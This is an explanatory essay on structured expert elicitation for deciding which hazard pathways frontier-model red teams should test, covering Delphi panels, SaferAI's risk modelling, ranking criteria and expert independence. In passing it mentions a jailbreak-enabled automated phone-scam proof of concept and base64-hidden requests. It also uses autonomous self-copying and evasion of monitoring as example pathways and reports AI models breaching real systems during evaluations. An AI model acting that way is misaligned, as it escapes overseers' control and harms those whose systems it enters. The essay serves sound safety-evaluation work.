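# Structured expert elicitation for choosing what frontier-model red teams test

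## What a red team has to choose, and how experts are asked

Structured expert elicitation collects expert judgements through a fixed, recorded procedure designed to limit known biases. American military researchers developed an early form of it in the 1950s, and nuclear regulators later used it to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. It can also help decide how to test a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies and governments test such models with red teams, people who probe a model for harmful behaviour or capabilities, sometimes with the help of automated tools. A red team can test only some of the ways a model might cause harm, so someone has to choose among them, usually with little evidence.

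Each such route is a hazard pathway, a sequence of steps by which a model could contribute to a harm. A telephone fraud, for example, runs from finding a victim through winning the victim's trust to collecting the money. A threat model specifies the pathway, who or what could cause the harm, and what the AI model would add. For the fraud, it might describe a swindler with little technical skill who uses an AI model to conduct the conversations. Uplift is how much the AI model increases an actor's chance or scale of success compared with existing tools. Even a fluent model provides no uplift if recorded messages and a rented call centre already serve the swindler just as well.

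### Red teams and benchmarks

Cybersecurity teams practised red teaming long before AI developers took it up. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains that a cybersecurity red team simulates an adversary's attacks to help defenders protect a system in operation. AI red teams have broadened this role. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's team, which dates from 2018, also acts as an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024) described red teaming as domain experts spending time with a model to find out what it can do and to break its safeguards.

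A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. It is easy to repeat and its results can be compared across models, but its designers had to know in advance which harm they were measuring. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that benchmarks measure notions of harm that already exist, while a new capability may bring a harm for which nobody has written questions. In their example, Microsoft's testers gave a model a prompt that overcame its refusals and supplied it with persuasion techniques, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The result was a proof of concept for an automated phone scam. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable discovery by outside testers, who found that GPT-4o's speech functions sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. *Reality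 Check* (2025), a paper on evaluation methods, also says that red teaming can simulate real use in a way that static benchmarks cannot.

The boundary between red teaming and automated testing shifts because developers turn red-team findings into automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues say that whether people or benchmarks should test a given area depends on how mature the existing benchmarks are and how much confidence they deserve. Red teams therefore tend to spend their time on the areas with the weakest measurements, where those measurements can help least in deciding what to test.

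### Three pathways out of twelve

Expert time is scarce. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers and lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. By October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and it found fully manual testing impractical at that volume. Automation lets a team test more widely, but it helps less with pathways on which only a specialist can tell a useful answer from a plausible wrong one. Specialists also can't stand in for one another across fields, so a virologist's spare time doesn't help with a test of network intrusion.

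The longer a red team waits for a version close to the finished product, the less time it has to test before release. Ahmad and colleagues describe this trade-off by stage of development. An early snapshot without safety measures can reveal a model's underlying abilities, but it is harder to use and may not show their full extent. Later training can also make the findings obsolete. A version with most safeguards in place is closer to the product, but only the released system matches what users get, and testing it means testing after they already have access.

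Suppose a red team has listed twelve hazard pathways for a new model but can test only three of them properly. Expert ratings put network intrusion first and a biological pathway second, with telephone fraud and autonomous self-copying almost level in third and fourth place. The order of the first two makes no practical difference, since the team will test both. But the small gap between fraud and self-copying determines which of them the team tests and which is still untested when the model is released. A procedure that produces close agreement about the top of the list but leaves third place unclear has therefore failed where the team needed it.

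A low rank doesn't show that a pathway is safe, because the nine that miss the cut are never tested. The team could instead test all twelve, giving each a quarter of the effort that each of the top three would have received, but those tests might be too shallow to find what a determined attacker would find. The AI Safety Institute took a middle course, starting with broad automated question sets to point the experts towards areas worth a deeper look. Even so, its initial agenda covered risks that were significant and plausible and that it had the staff or partners to test. A pathway can therefore miss the cut because nobody is available to test it, even if it is important, and a single ranked list can hide that reason.

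It is hard to learn from the research literature how teams make this choice. Sinha and colleagues draw on a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage. Sinha and colleagues would have teams use this stage to estimate the value of a system's assets and the likelihood of an attack on them. Some of the AI teams may well have done such work without writing it up, but readers can't check.

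### Why past incidents cannot settle the choice

Instead of asking experts, a red team could count past incidents and test for more of the same. Lists of incidents are a sensible place to begin, but they record what earlier models did, and some behaviours appear only in more capable ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. A large model can often read instructions in base64, so an attacker can use it to hide a malicious request. A smaller model may not understand the encoding. They call such a model "capability constrained" and say that running the test on it would probably waste resources. An incident log drawn from small models would contain no attacks of this kind, and we could not infer from their absence whether the next, larger model is vulnerable.

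Capabilities can also change faster than incidents accumulate in a log. When the AI Safety Institute tested language models on 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5% for models from 2021 to 60% for those from 2023. If a planner in 2023 had reviewed the previous two years of incidents, most of them would have involved models that could not answer the questions.

Other harms are too rare or too severe to wait for. Nuclear engineers faced this problem first. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on the method of a large American reactor study, gives rarity or severity as a reason observation could not resolve the phenomena, and says the experts who had studied them had the best available information. A clean record proves little. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance of five years without one is about 95%. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the chance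 of five years without one is 99.5%. Five quiet years therefore barely distinguish the two risks, though a planner would treat them very differently.

Expert opinion is not a replacement for data that someone could collect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long experience with expert elicitation, and its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* says that the practice evaluates and integrates existing knowledge but does not necessarily create new knowledge. It describes elicitation as a viable alternative when further data collection or modelling is impractical. A red team should therefore give experts benchmark results and documented incidents as evidence, and ask for their judgement on the questions that remain open.

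### Three ways of asking

In a Delphi panel, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The main product is a set of ratings, so the team with twelve pathways would receive a typical score for each, usually the median (the middle answer when all are in order), with some measure of how far the panel still disagreed. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists the distortions that anonymity and the rest of the design should reduce: the influence of dominant individuals, talk that serves personal or group interests more than the problem, and pressure to conform.

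An expert survey asks many people the same questions once, without letting them hear one another's answers, and produces a distribution of opinion. The team might learn that 60 of 100 respondents would test the fraud pathway, 25 consider it a waste of money, and the rest have no view. This spread is useful because, as Dalkey observed, experts with apparently equal credentials are likely to give quite different answers to the same question. The NRC says the ultimate objective of using expert judgement is to represent "the center, body, and range" of a technical community's views. A survey's weakness is that nobody has to defend an answer, so the team can't tell from the percentages alone whether respondents disagree because they know different things or because they read the question differently.

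In a threat-model workshop, people from several fields meet to work out how a harm could come about. They write scenarios, which should be specific enough to test. Microsoft's red team describes its own operations by the system, the actor, the tactics and procedures, the weakness that lets the attack succeed, and the impact, which indicates how much detail a scenario needs. Nuclear regulators use a similar exercise, the Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table, in which experts identify technical issues and then judge their significance. The organisers typically do not define the outcomes in advance. The NRC also considers it essential that experts' judgements are challenged, for example in interactive workshops.

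Open argument exposes experts to the social pressures that Delphi tries to exclude, so a workshop is a poor way to settle a ranking. It is much better for finding a pathway that the list of twelve left out. A panel or survey can only rate the pathways that someone has written down, unless its organisers also invite additions.

### From RAND to AI testing

Delphi was developed at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced its distinctive feature, repeated questioning with controlled feedback, which Dalkey dates to 1953. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes their exercise, in which seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first anonymous answers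 ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

The spread of estimates had shrunk from a hundredfold to little more than twofold, but nobody could say whether the answer had improved. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) states the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) found that answers converged markedly over the rounds in most cases. RAND tested accuracy in 1968 with questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students from the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-type questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates worse and anonymous feedback made them better. The average error was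 larger when first-round answers were more widely spread, so disagreement within a group was a useful sign of likely error.

Dalkey also had an argument for the median that needs no experiment. When the answers are put in order, those on the far side of the median from the truth are at least as far from the truth as the median is, so the median is at least as close to the truth as half the group. The argument requires a quantity with a true value, such as a population or a date. A score from one to nine for how much a pathway deserves testing has no true value, and the students' success with almanac facts carries over to it only by analogy. Sackman (1974) went further in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published. He judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, though perhaps useful as an informal exercise, and wanted rigorous questionnaires in its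 place.

The use of expert judgement became more formal in nuclear safety. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes his plan to calculate the probabilities of many chains of component failures and add them up. The study appeared in 1975, and a review committee criticised it heavily three years later. Its successor, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* describes how the study team responded to the criticism with a formal process for eliciting and documenting expert judgement. The experts considered only the issues likely to contribute most to the plants' risk, so the team first had to choose those issues, much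 as a red team has to choose what to test.

Experts came into AI testing as testers. OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and bias. Ahmad and colleagues explain that company staff generally set the initial priorities because they know the early results and the expected capabilities, and that outside experts then refine or widen the list.

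The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and called it the first state-backed organisation of its kind. The institute set its initial agenda after "engagement across industry and academia", a phrase that does not specify how people were consulted. In one early project, specialists from the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into stages and the stages into discrete tasks, and the project then scored language models on those tasks. Expert judgement therefore shaped what was tested, but the project included no comparison with people working without a model, so it could not measure uplift. These accounts show that AI testing brought in experts in 2022 and 2023, but they do not show that it adopted the recorded procedures RAND and the nuclear regulators had developed for questioning them.

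### Two senses of "elicitation"

AI testers also use "elicitation" to mean capability elicitation, which is getting the best performance out of a model after its training. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers may write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or generate many answers and keep the best. The gains can equal those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a tester who just types in a question may badly underestimate what a skilled user could get from the model.

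Expert elicitation, by contrast, draws judgements out of people. For the team with twelve pathways, expert elicitation helps to pick the three to test, and capability elicitation affects whether the results on those three show what the model can do. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at capability elicitation and in the computing power they can afford, so how hard the testers should push depends on the actor in the threat model. A weak attempt yields a reassuring result, and if experts use that result as evidence when they next rank the pathways, they may put the pathway below the cut because of the weak testing rather than its actual danger.

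## Setting out the hazard pathways and the criteria for ranking them

Whoever writes the list of pathways partly determines the result before any expert rates them. The red team in the earlier example started with twelve hazard pathways. If it had divided the same harms into five pathways or fifty, it might have tested a different three.

### Dividing a domain into pathways

Experts cannot sensibly rate a domain as broad as cyber-attacks. One will picture a teenager defacing a website and another a government shutting down a power grid, and their scores will differ for that reason alone. The people who draw up the list of hazards therefore divide each domain by actor, target, method and harm. The number of combinations grows quickly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, combines five levels of attacker,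 target sectors from government lists of critical infrastructure, and seven types of attack. The attacker levels come from a RAND scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the attack types come from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). This gives 560 combinations, even with a single measure of harm, economic damage in dollars.

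The next step is to work out the sequence of events in each combination worth keeping, which engineers do in two standard ways. In a fault tree, they start from the harm and work backwards to everything that had to happen first, which helps expose what a known harm requires. For the telephone fraud, the victim must send money, and before that must believe the caller, having first picked up the phone. In an event tree, they start from an initial event and follow the branches forward, which can reveal a harm that nobody had in mind. The same call might end with the victim hanging up, ringing the bank or paying.

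Some domains have ready-made stages. Rodriguez and colleagues use the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. For biological threats, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Stage names like these are usually enough for ranking.

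Murray and colleagues leave out of the chain any step that the attacker could do without or whose failure an earlier step already covers. For example, a forged caller number may help a scammer, but many scams succeed without one, so they would leave it out. Including it as a requirement would make the calculated chance of success too low.

### How fine the items should be

Suppose experts divide 100 points among the twelve pathways according to expected harm. Network intrusion gets 34, the biological pathway 26, telephone fraud 11, autonomous self-copying 10 and evasion of monitoring 9, and the other seven get 10 in total. The table shows what happens to the top three when the pathways are divided differently but every expert's opinion stays the same.

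| How the list divides the harms | Top three | Fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | Intrusion 34, biological 26, fraud 11 | Self-copying 10 |
| Fraud split into calls posing as a relative (6) and as a bank (5) | Intrusion 34, biological 26, self-copying 10 | Evasion of monitoring 9 |
| Intrusion split into hospital ransomware (18) and theft of company data (16) | Biological 26, ransomware 18, data theft 16 | Fraud 11 |
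| Self-copying merged with evasion of monitoring | Intrusion 34, biological 26, merged item 19 | Fraud 11 |

Fraud is selected only when the original list is used. When experts allocate points, splitting a pathway divides its score, which lowers a middling pathway's rank but can give a high-scoring one two places. When experts instead rate pathways from one to nine, someone who gave network intrusion an eight may well give both halves an eight, so the domain with the most detailed entries tends to fill the top of the list. That favours whichever specialist did most of the drafting. A team can check for this by recomputing the ranking with the items near the cutoff split and merged. If a different pathway comes third, the team can't rely on the ranking for that place and will have to argue the choice on its merits.

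The number of steps in a pathway also matters. If an attack has six steps that each succeed 80% of the time, its overall chance of success is about 26%, whereas an expert judging the attack as a whole might have said 40%. That expert could also easily overlook that if an AI model raises each step from 80% to 90%, the overall chance doubles to about 53%.

Murray and colleagues see advantages both in splitting an attack into narrow steps and in keeping the steps broad. Narrow steps are easier to estimate, they show where an attack is hardest, and they match benchmarks, which usually measure narrow abilities. But a detailed chain leaves out routes that an expert might have considered when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so that the combined figure describes no coherent attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting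 a step once an expert can estimate it. They also keep a step whole if data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

### SaferAI's method, from scenario to estimate

Murray and colleagues first cut their 560 combinations to a representative few. They favour scenarios that have been common in the past and drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. They then make sure the remaining scenarios cover different ways AI could matter: giving attackers new abilities, increasing the volume of attacks, or enabling something previously impossible. Cybersecurity experts check the selection.

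Next they build a model of each scenario. They define risk as the frequency of attempts times the probability of success times the harm, and for deliberate misuse they divide frequency in two:

annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an illustration of the telephone fraud with invented figures, 200 swindlers without AI make 50 calls each a year, 2% of the calls succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000, so the annual harm is $1 million. With a model to conduct the conversations, 300 swindlers make 200 calls each and 3% succeed, so the harm rises to $9 million. More swindlers account for a factor of 1.5, more calls for a factor of 4, and better persuasion for another 1.5. A red team that tested only the model's persuasiveness would miss the increase in calls, which is the largest part of the uplift.

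The estimates without AI come first because uplift is measured against them. The SaferAI team takes them from historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. To test the review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he read carefully, but he was only one reviewer, and catching planted errors doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

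The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that experts can use as evidence about a factor. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks. They consider red-team results and uplift studies more comprehensive, but too expensive and too closely tied to one model to serve as a lasting measure. A benchmark qualifies if the best models still score well below the maximum, researchers accept it, and its tasks resemble the step being assessed. The team ranks the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five, from easy to hard.

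Experts then link the indicator to the factor. For example, they might take a coding task, suppose it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten, and estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Repeating the question for harder tasks gives a curve that relates benchmark score to probability. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, in which they make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them privately. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field, so few red teams could do this for all twelve pathways, and it makes more sense to do it for the two or three near the cutoff.

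To save that time, Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as the experts. The models' estimates closely followed those of one of the two human expert groups. Their uplift estimates for pairs of similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which is evidence that the estimates are consistent but little evidence that they are accurate.

The last step combines the experts' estimates. When an attack needs every step in a chain, the probabilities multiply. When either of two independent routes would be enough, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂), so two routes with a 30% chance each give 51%. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times, choosing an expert at random each time. This gives a range of possible annual losses and shows which uncertain factor changes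 the total most. Further testing of that factor could be worthwhile.

Murray and colleagues concede several weaknesses. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so the ranges probably understate risks in which rare disasters cause most of the harm. The researchers would model those risks separately. They also leave out the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it, although easier attacks should attract more people. Favouring historically common scenarios also makes it harder for unfamiliar ones to reach the list.

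### Lists from observed misuse

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely even more heavily on the historical record. They examined over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber-attacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, including activity on Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. They also used the security firm Mandiant's breach investigations and a public database of major cyber incidents. From these sources they selected seven attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (attacks on databases through web forms and similar inputs), zero-day attacks (which exploit unknown flaws) and cross-site scripting (which plants malicious code in web pages).

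The DeepMind team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort or skill. A model that makes one of these stages much easier may bring the whole attack within reach of more people, while speeding up an already easy stage changes little. The team drew on Mandiant's records and also asked experts to estimate the relative resources each phase of historical attacks required. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

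The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges chosen from those of Pattern Labs, an outside company. The model had to find a hidden "flag" in each within 30 commands. It solved 11: both of the simplest, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30% in malware development, but only 11% in reconnaissance and about 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also argued that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion, where this model did better.

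Each percentage is based on a small number of tasks, and solve rates only indirectly measure the fall in an attacker's costs, which the framework is meant to capture. The low exploitation score also goes out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The bottleneck analysis is less outdated because it depends on what attacks cost people to carry out and can be rerun with each new model.

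The advantage of a list built from observed misuse is that someone has tried everything on it. But it contains only attempts that investigators detected, by attackers using the models available at the time. Later studies that use the list can also repeat its omissions. Murray and colleagues took their attack types from the DeepMind framework, so their 560 combinations left out any method not among its seven.

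Murray and colleagues give an example of a scenario they left out. Experts had suggested that an AI agent might attack autonomous vehicles with an AI worm, which would combine a new actor, a new target and a new method. Writing in December 2025, Murray and colleagues thought the omission might be justified over a twelve-month horizon because such scenarios were probably a small part of the total risk. By August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. These breaches show that twelve months was long enough for a new kind of actor to appear, but they don't refute the claim about total risk, because they came out of testing and may have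 cost far less than a year of ordinary ransomware.

### Lists that start from possible harms

The alternative is to start with harms that have never happened and ask what prevents them. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), a proposal led from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, takes this approach. It lists the AI developments that might lower each of the barriers to misusing biology that a National Academies panel identified in 2018. The list therefore includes capabilities that no model had yet shown, and it covers specialised biological models as well as chatbots.

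Pannu and colleagues argue that pathogens found in nature are a poor guide to how dangerous an engineered one could be, because natural selection tends to favour pathogens that can coexist with their hosts. Two small studies from 2023 and early 2024 found no statistically significant improvement in attack planning among people with access to a language model, compared with people who had only a search engine, but Pannu and colleagues did not consider these results predictive of later models.

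A forward-looking list has no frequencies to check it against. It can grow indefinitely, and its contents depend on what its authors can imagine. An AI development may lower one barrier but leave the attack as hard as before, because the attacker still lacks equipment or practical skill. A red team will want items from both sources, each marked to show whether anyone has observed it. Otherwise raters may score a pathway low on likelihood simply because nobody has tried it.

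### What should count in the ranking

Experts also need to know which criteria to rank the pathways by. If one expert rates likelihood and another rates severity, the average of their ratings means very little. The usual criteria are likelihood, severity, uplift, irreversibility and testability, and published schemes combine them in different ways.

SaferAI's formula multiplies likelihood by severity. This allows direct comparison, but the result depends heavily on the least certain number. A disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a year carries an expected annual loss of $100 million, far above the $9 million for the fraud. If the true chance is one in 100,000, a difference few experts could detect, the expected loss is $10 million, almost level with the fraud.

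OpenAI uses criteria as gates. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets five conditions for a Tracked Category, an area the company measures for every covered release:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm through frontier AI.
- Measurable: evaluations exist, or the company can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
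- Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with the tools of, for example, 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

An area has to meet all five criteria, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement passed. Likelihood hardly matters, because a pathway only has to be plausible. Telephone fraud might rank third by expected harm, but it would fail on severity unless its losses became enormous.

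OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria, and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories, which cover areas that deserve study but do not meet all five conditions. The company explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A nuclear weapon is severe enough to qualify, so this pathway is left out largely because it is hard to test. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The Research Categories answer part of this objection, since they commit the company to developing threat models and tests for five further areas, but these are still limited to dangers that someone has already named.

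A red team can avoid the difficulty by scoring testability in a separate column. A pathway that is important but hard to test may need a proxy task, a partner with security clearance or a different kind of safeguard.

Any measure of uplift needs a baseline, and the "net new" condition uses 2021. A new model can therefore count as dangerous even if its competitors already offer the same help. A team that instead compared each model with the one before might find only a small increase each time and never notice how large the total had become. However, a fixed baseline is little help in estimating how much one more release would add to the danger.

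Pannu and colleagues put severity and irreversibility first. They would give priority to capabilities that substantially simplify, accelerate or enable biological work that could cause a new human pandemic, an equivalent outbreak among animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. They want these capabilities evaluated before release, because there may be little chance of stopping such a harm once it has started. They reject "bioweapons planning" as a test target because they consider it ambiguous and too narrow, and they would count harms regardless of intent. A list organised by attackers and targets tends to leave out laboratory accidents, which could start the same pandemic.

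These schemes also need revision as models improve. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyber capability, the higher of two danger levels. The Free Press Journal added that much of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI had stated in version 2 that it had no model at the Critical level, but on 1 September 2026 it placed Astra there. Legal duties can also add hazards to the list. The European Union's Code of Practice treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Code and with Californian law.

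### Why an attacker's choice is not a fixed frequency

Likelihood raises a further problem when a person causes the harm, because an attacker can find out which routes the defenders have closed and choose another. A valve's failure rate, by contrast, does not depend on which valves the inspectors checked.

Suppose attackers have two routes. The first succeeds 30% of the time and the second 20%, and in past incidents 90% of attackers chose the first. The overall success rate is 29%. A developer then tests the first route and adds safeguards that reduce its success rate to 5%. If attackers kept choosing routes at the old frequencies, overall success would drop to 6.5%. But attackers who notice the change will move to the second route, where their success rate will be 20%. The developer would have overestimated the benefit of its safeguards, and would now need to test the second route, which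 looked unimportant when experts ranked it.

The US National Research Council, an advisory body, raised this objection in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). The department had represented terrorists' decisions as probabilities in an event tree, much as engineers treat component failures. The council wanted models in which terrorists observe American defences and pursue their own goals. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that no single method was likely to be enough, and they considered probabilistic and decision-based approaches together. Models of strategic attackers are limited too, because the analyst must guess what the attackers want and how much they know.

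A probability can still be useful if the question states the conditions. Experts can estimate how often a given kind of actor would choose a route under today's safeguards, and then what the same actor would do if the developer closed it. Murray and colleagues ask how frequency changes as models become more capable, but not how it changes as defences improve. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and they plan to keep updating their attack chains. The team with twelve pathways would therefore ask the experts to rank the other nine again, assuming safeguards have blocked the top three.

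## Choosing the experts and limiting shared assumptions

To rate the twelve pathways well, a panel has to know how each harm comes about, who might attempt it, what the AI model can do, and whether a test could measure the difference it makes. Hardly anyone knows all of this about even one pathway. For the telephone fraud, a bank investigator knows how the money leaves the victim's account, and a detective who has questioned swindlers knows why they prefer one trick to another. An engineer who uses the newest models can judge whether a model could keep up the conversation. An evaluation designer can tell whether a simulated call would be realistic enough to give a useful result.

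### Recruiting for each kind of knowledge

Experts on the harm itself are the easiest to find because they usually belong to a profession. Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, recruited mental-health workers for five Delphi studies on schizophrenia. They wrote to professional associations, universities and hospitals, searched the literature and LinkedIn, and asked for personal recommendations. They required at least a year's experience treating patients and offered the material in five languages. Of the 1,555 people who agreed to take part, 777 answered the first questionnaire, so a red team should invite many more experts than it needs. Relying only on recommendations would be quicker, but it tends to produce a panel of people who trained together.

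Police officers, intelligence analysts and breach investigators know how attackers behave, but they publish less. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives an example of what a panel might miss without them. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had already produced a nerve agent when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, the cult failed at the release stage. Yet most biological evaluations test whether a model helps with design and production. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood. A panel of virologists would probably leave the same gap.

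Knowledge of what models can do goes out of date within months, and many of the people who have it work for developers or government institutes. For test design, a team can recruit people who have run trials with human participants in any field.

Long experience is better evidence of good judgement in fields where people regularly learn whether their judgements were right. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a chapter on expert judgement, describes expertise as the result of deliberate practice, usually over ten years or more, and includes chess players among its examples. Chess players soon find out when a plan was bad, and fraud investigators see many cases through to the end, but nobody has forecast a series of AI-assisted pandemics and learned from the results. A virologist's credentials are therefore good evidence of knowledge about viruses but much weaker evidence of skill at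 forecasting a whole attack.

Secrecy shrinks the pool further. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who had spent decades in laboratories. She writes that the people who understand these risks best mostly work in laboratories, government agencies or national security, and are not the ones who write about them publicly. A team that recruits from published authors will miss them. Security clearances cause a different problem, since a cleared expert may be free to give a rating but not the reason for it, which leaves the other members unable to weigh that reason.

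Financial interests also complicate recruitment. Someone who sells biological tests benefits financially if the biological pathway ranks high, and a developer's engineer has an interest in how dangerous the product looks. Excluding both could leave the panel with nobody who knows the tests or the model. A more practical approach is to record each member's employer and funders beside the ratings, then recompute the ranking without each group in turn. If fraud ranks third only when the developer's staff are counted, the team should know that before it drops self-copying in favor of fraud.

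### Why ten experts may count as three

Averaging several experts' opinions cancels the mistakes that differ between experts but not the ones they all make, and people with the same training and employer are likely to share some. A short derivation shows how much these shared mistakes limit the benefit of averaging.

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, and each estimate equals the truth plus an error. Over many questions the errors average zero, and each expert's errors have the same variance σ², which is the average squared error. The average correlation between two experts' errors is r. At r = 0, one expert's error gives no hint of another's, and at r = 1 they always err together. Squaring the sum of the n errors gives n terms with an expected value of σ² and n(n − 1) cross terms with an average expected value of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average:

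variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m fully independent experts, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
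| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between experts, ten experts count as about 2.7 independent ones, and adding ten more raises the figure only to about 3.0. It can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many the team adds. Recruiting from a second community helps more. If five of the ten come from each community, with a correlation of 0.3 within each and 0.1 between them, the ten count as about 3.7 independent experts, compared with 3.0 for twenty from a single community.

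These correlations are illustrative, and nobody can measure the real one from a pathway ranking, because the ranking has no known right answer. Agreement between experts is a poor substitute, since they may agree because they are both right. A team could get a rough figure by asking the panel to predict results that will soon be known, such as a new model's scores on unpublished tests, and comparing the experts' errors. This would not reveal a bias that affects only their judgments about pathways. The derivation also leaves out any error that is constant across questions, so if the whole field always overrates one kind of harm, the problem is worse than the table suggests.

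### Groupthink, status and shared sources

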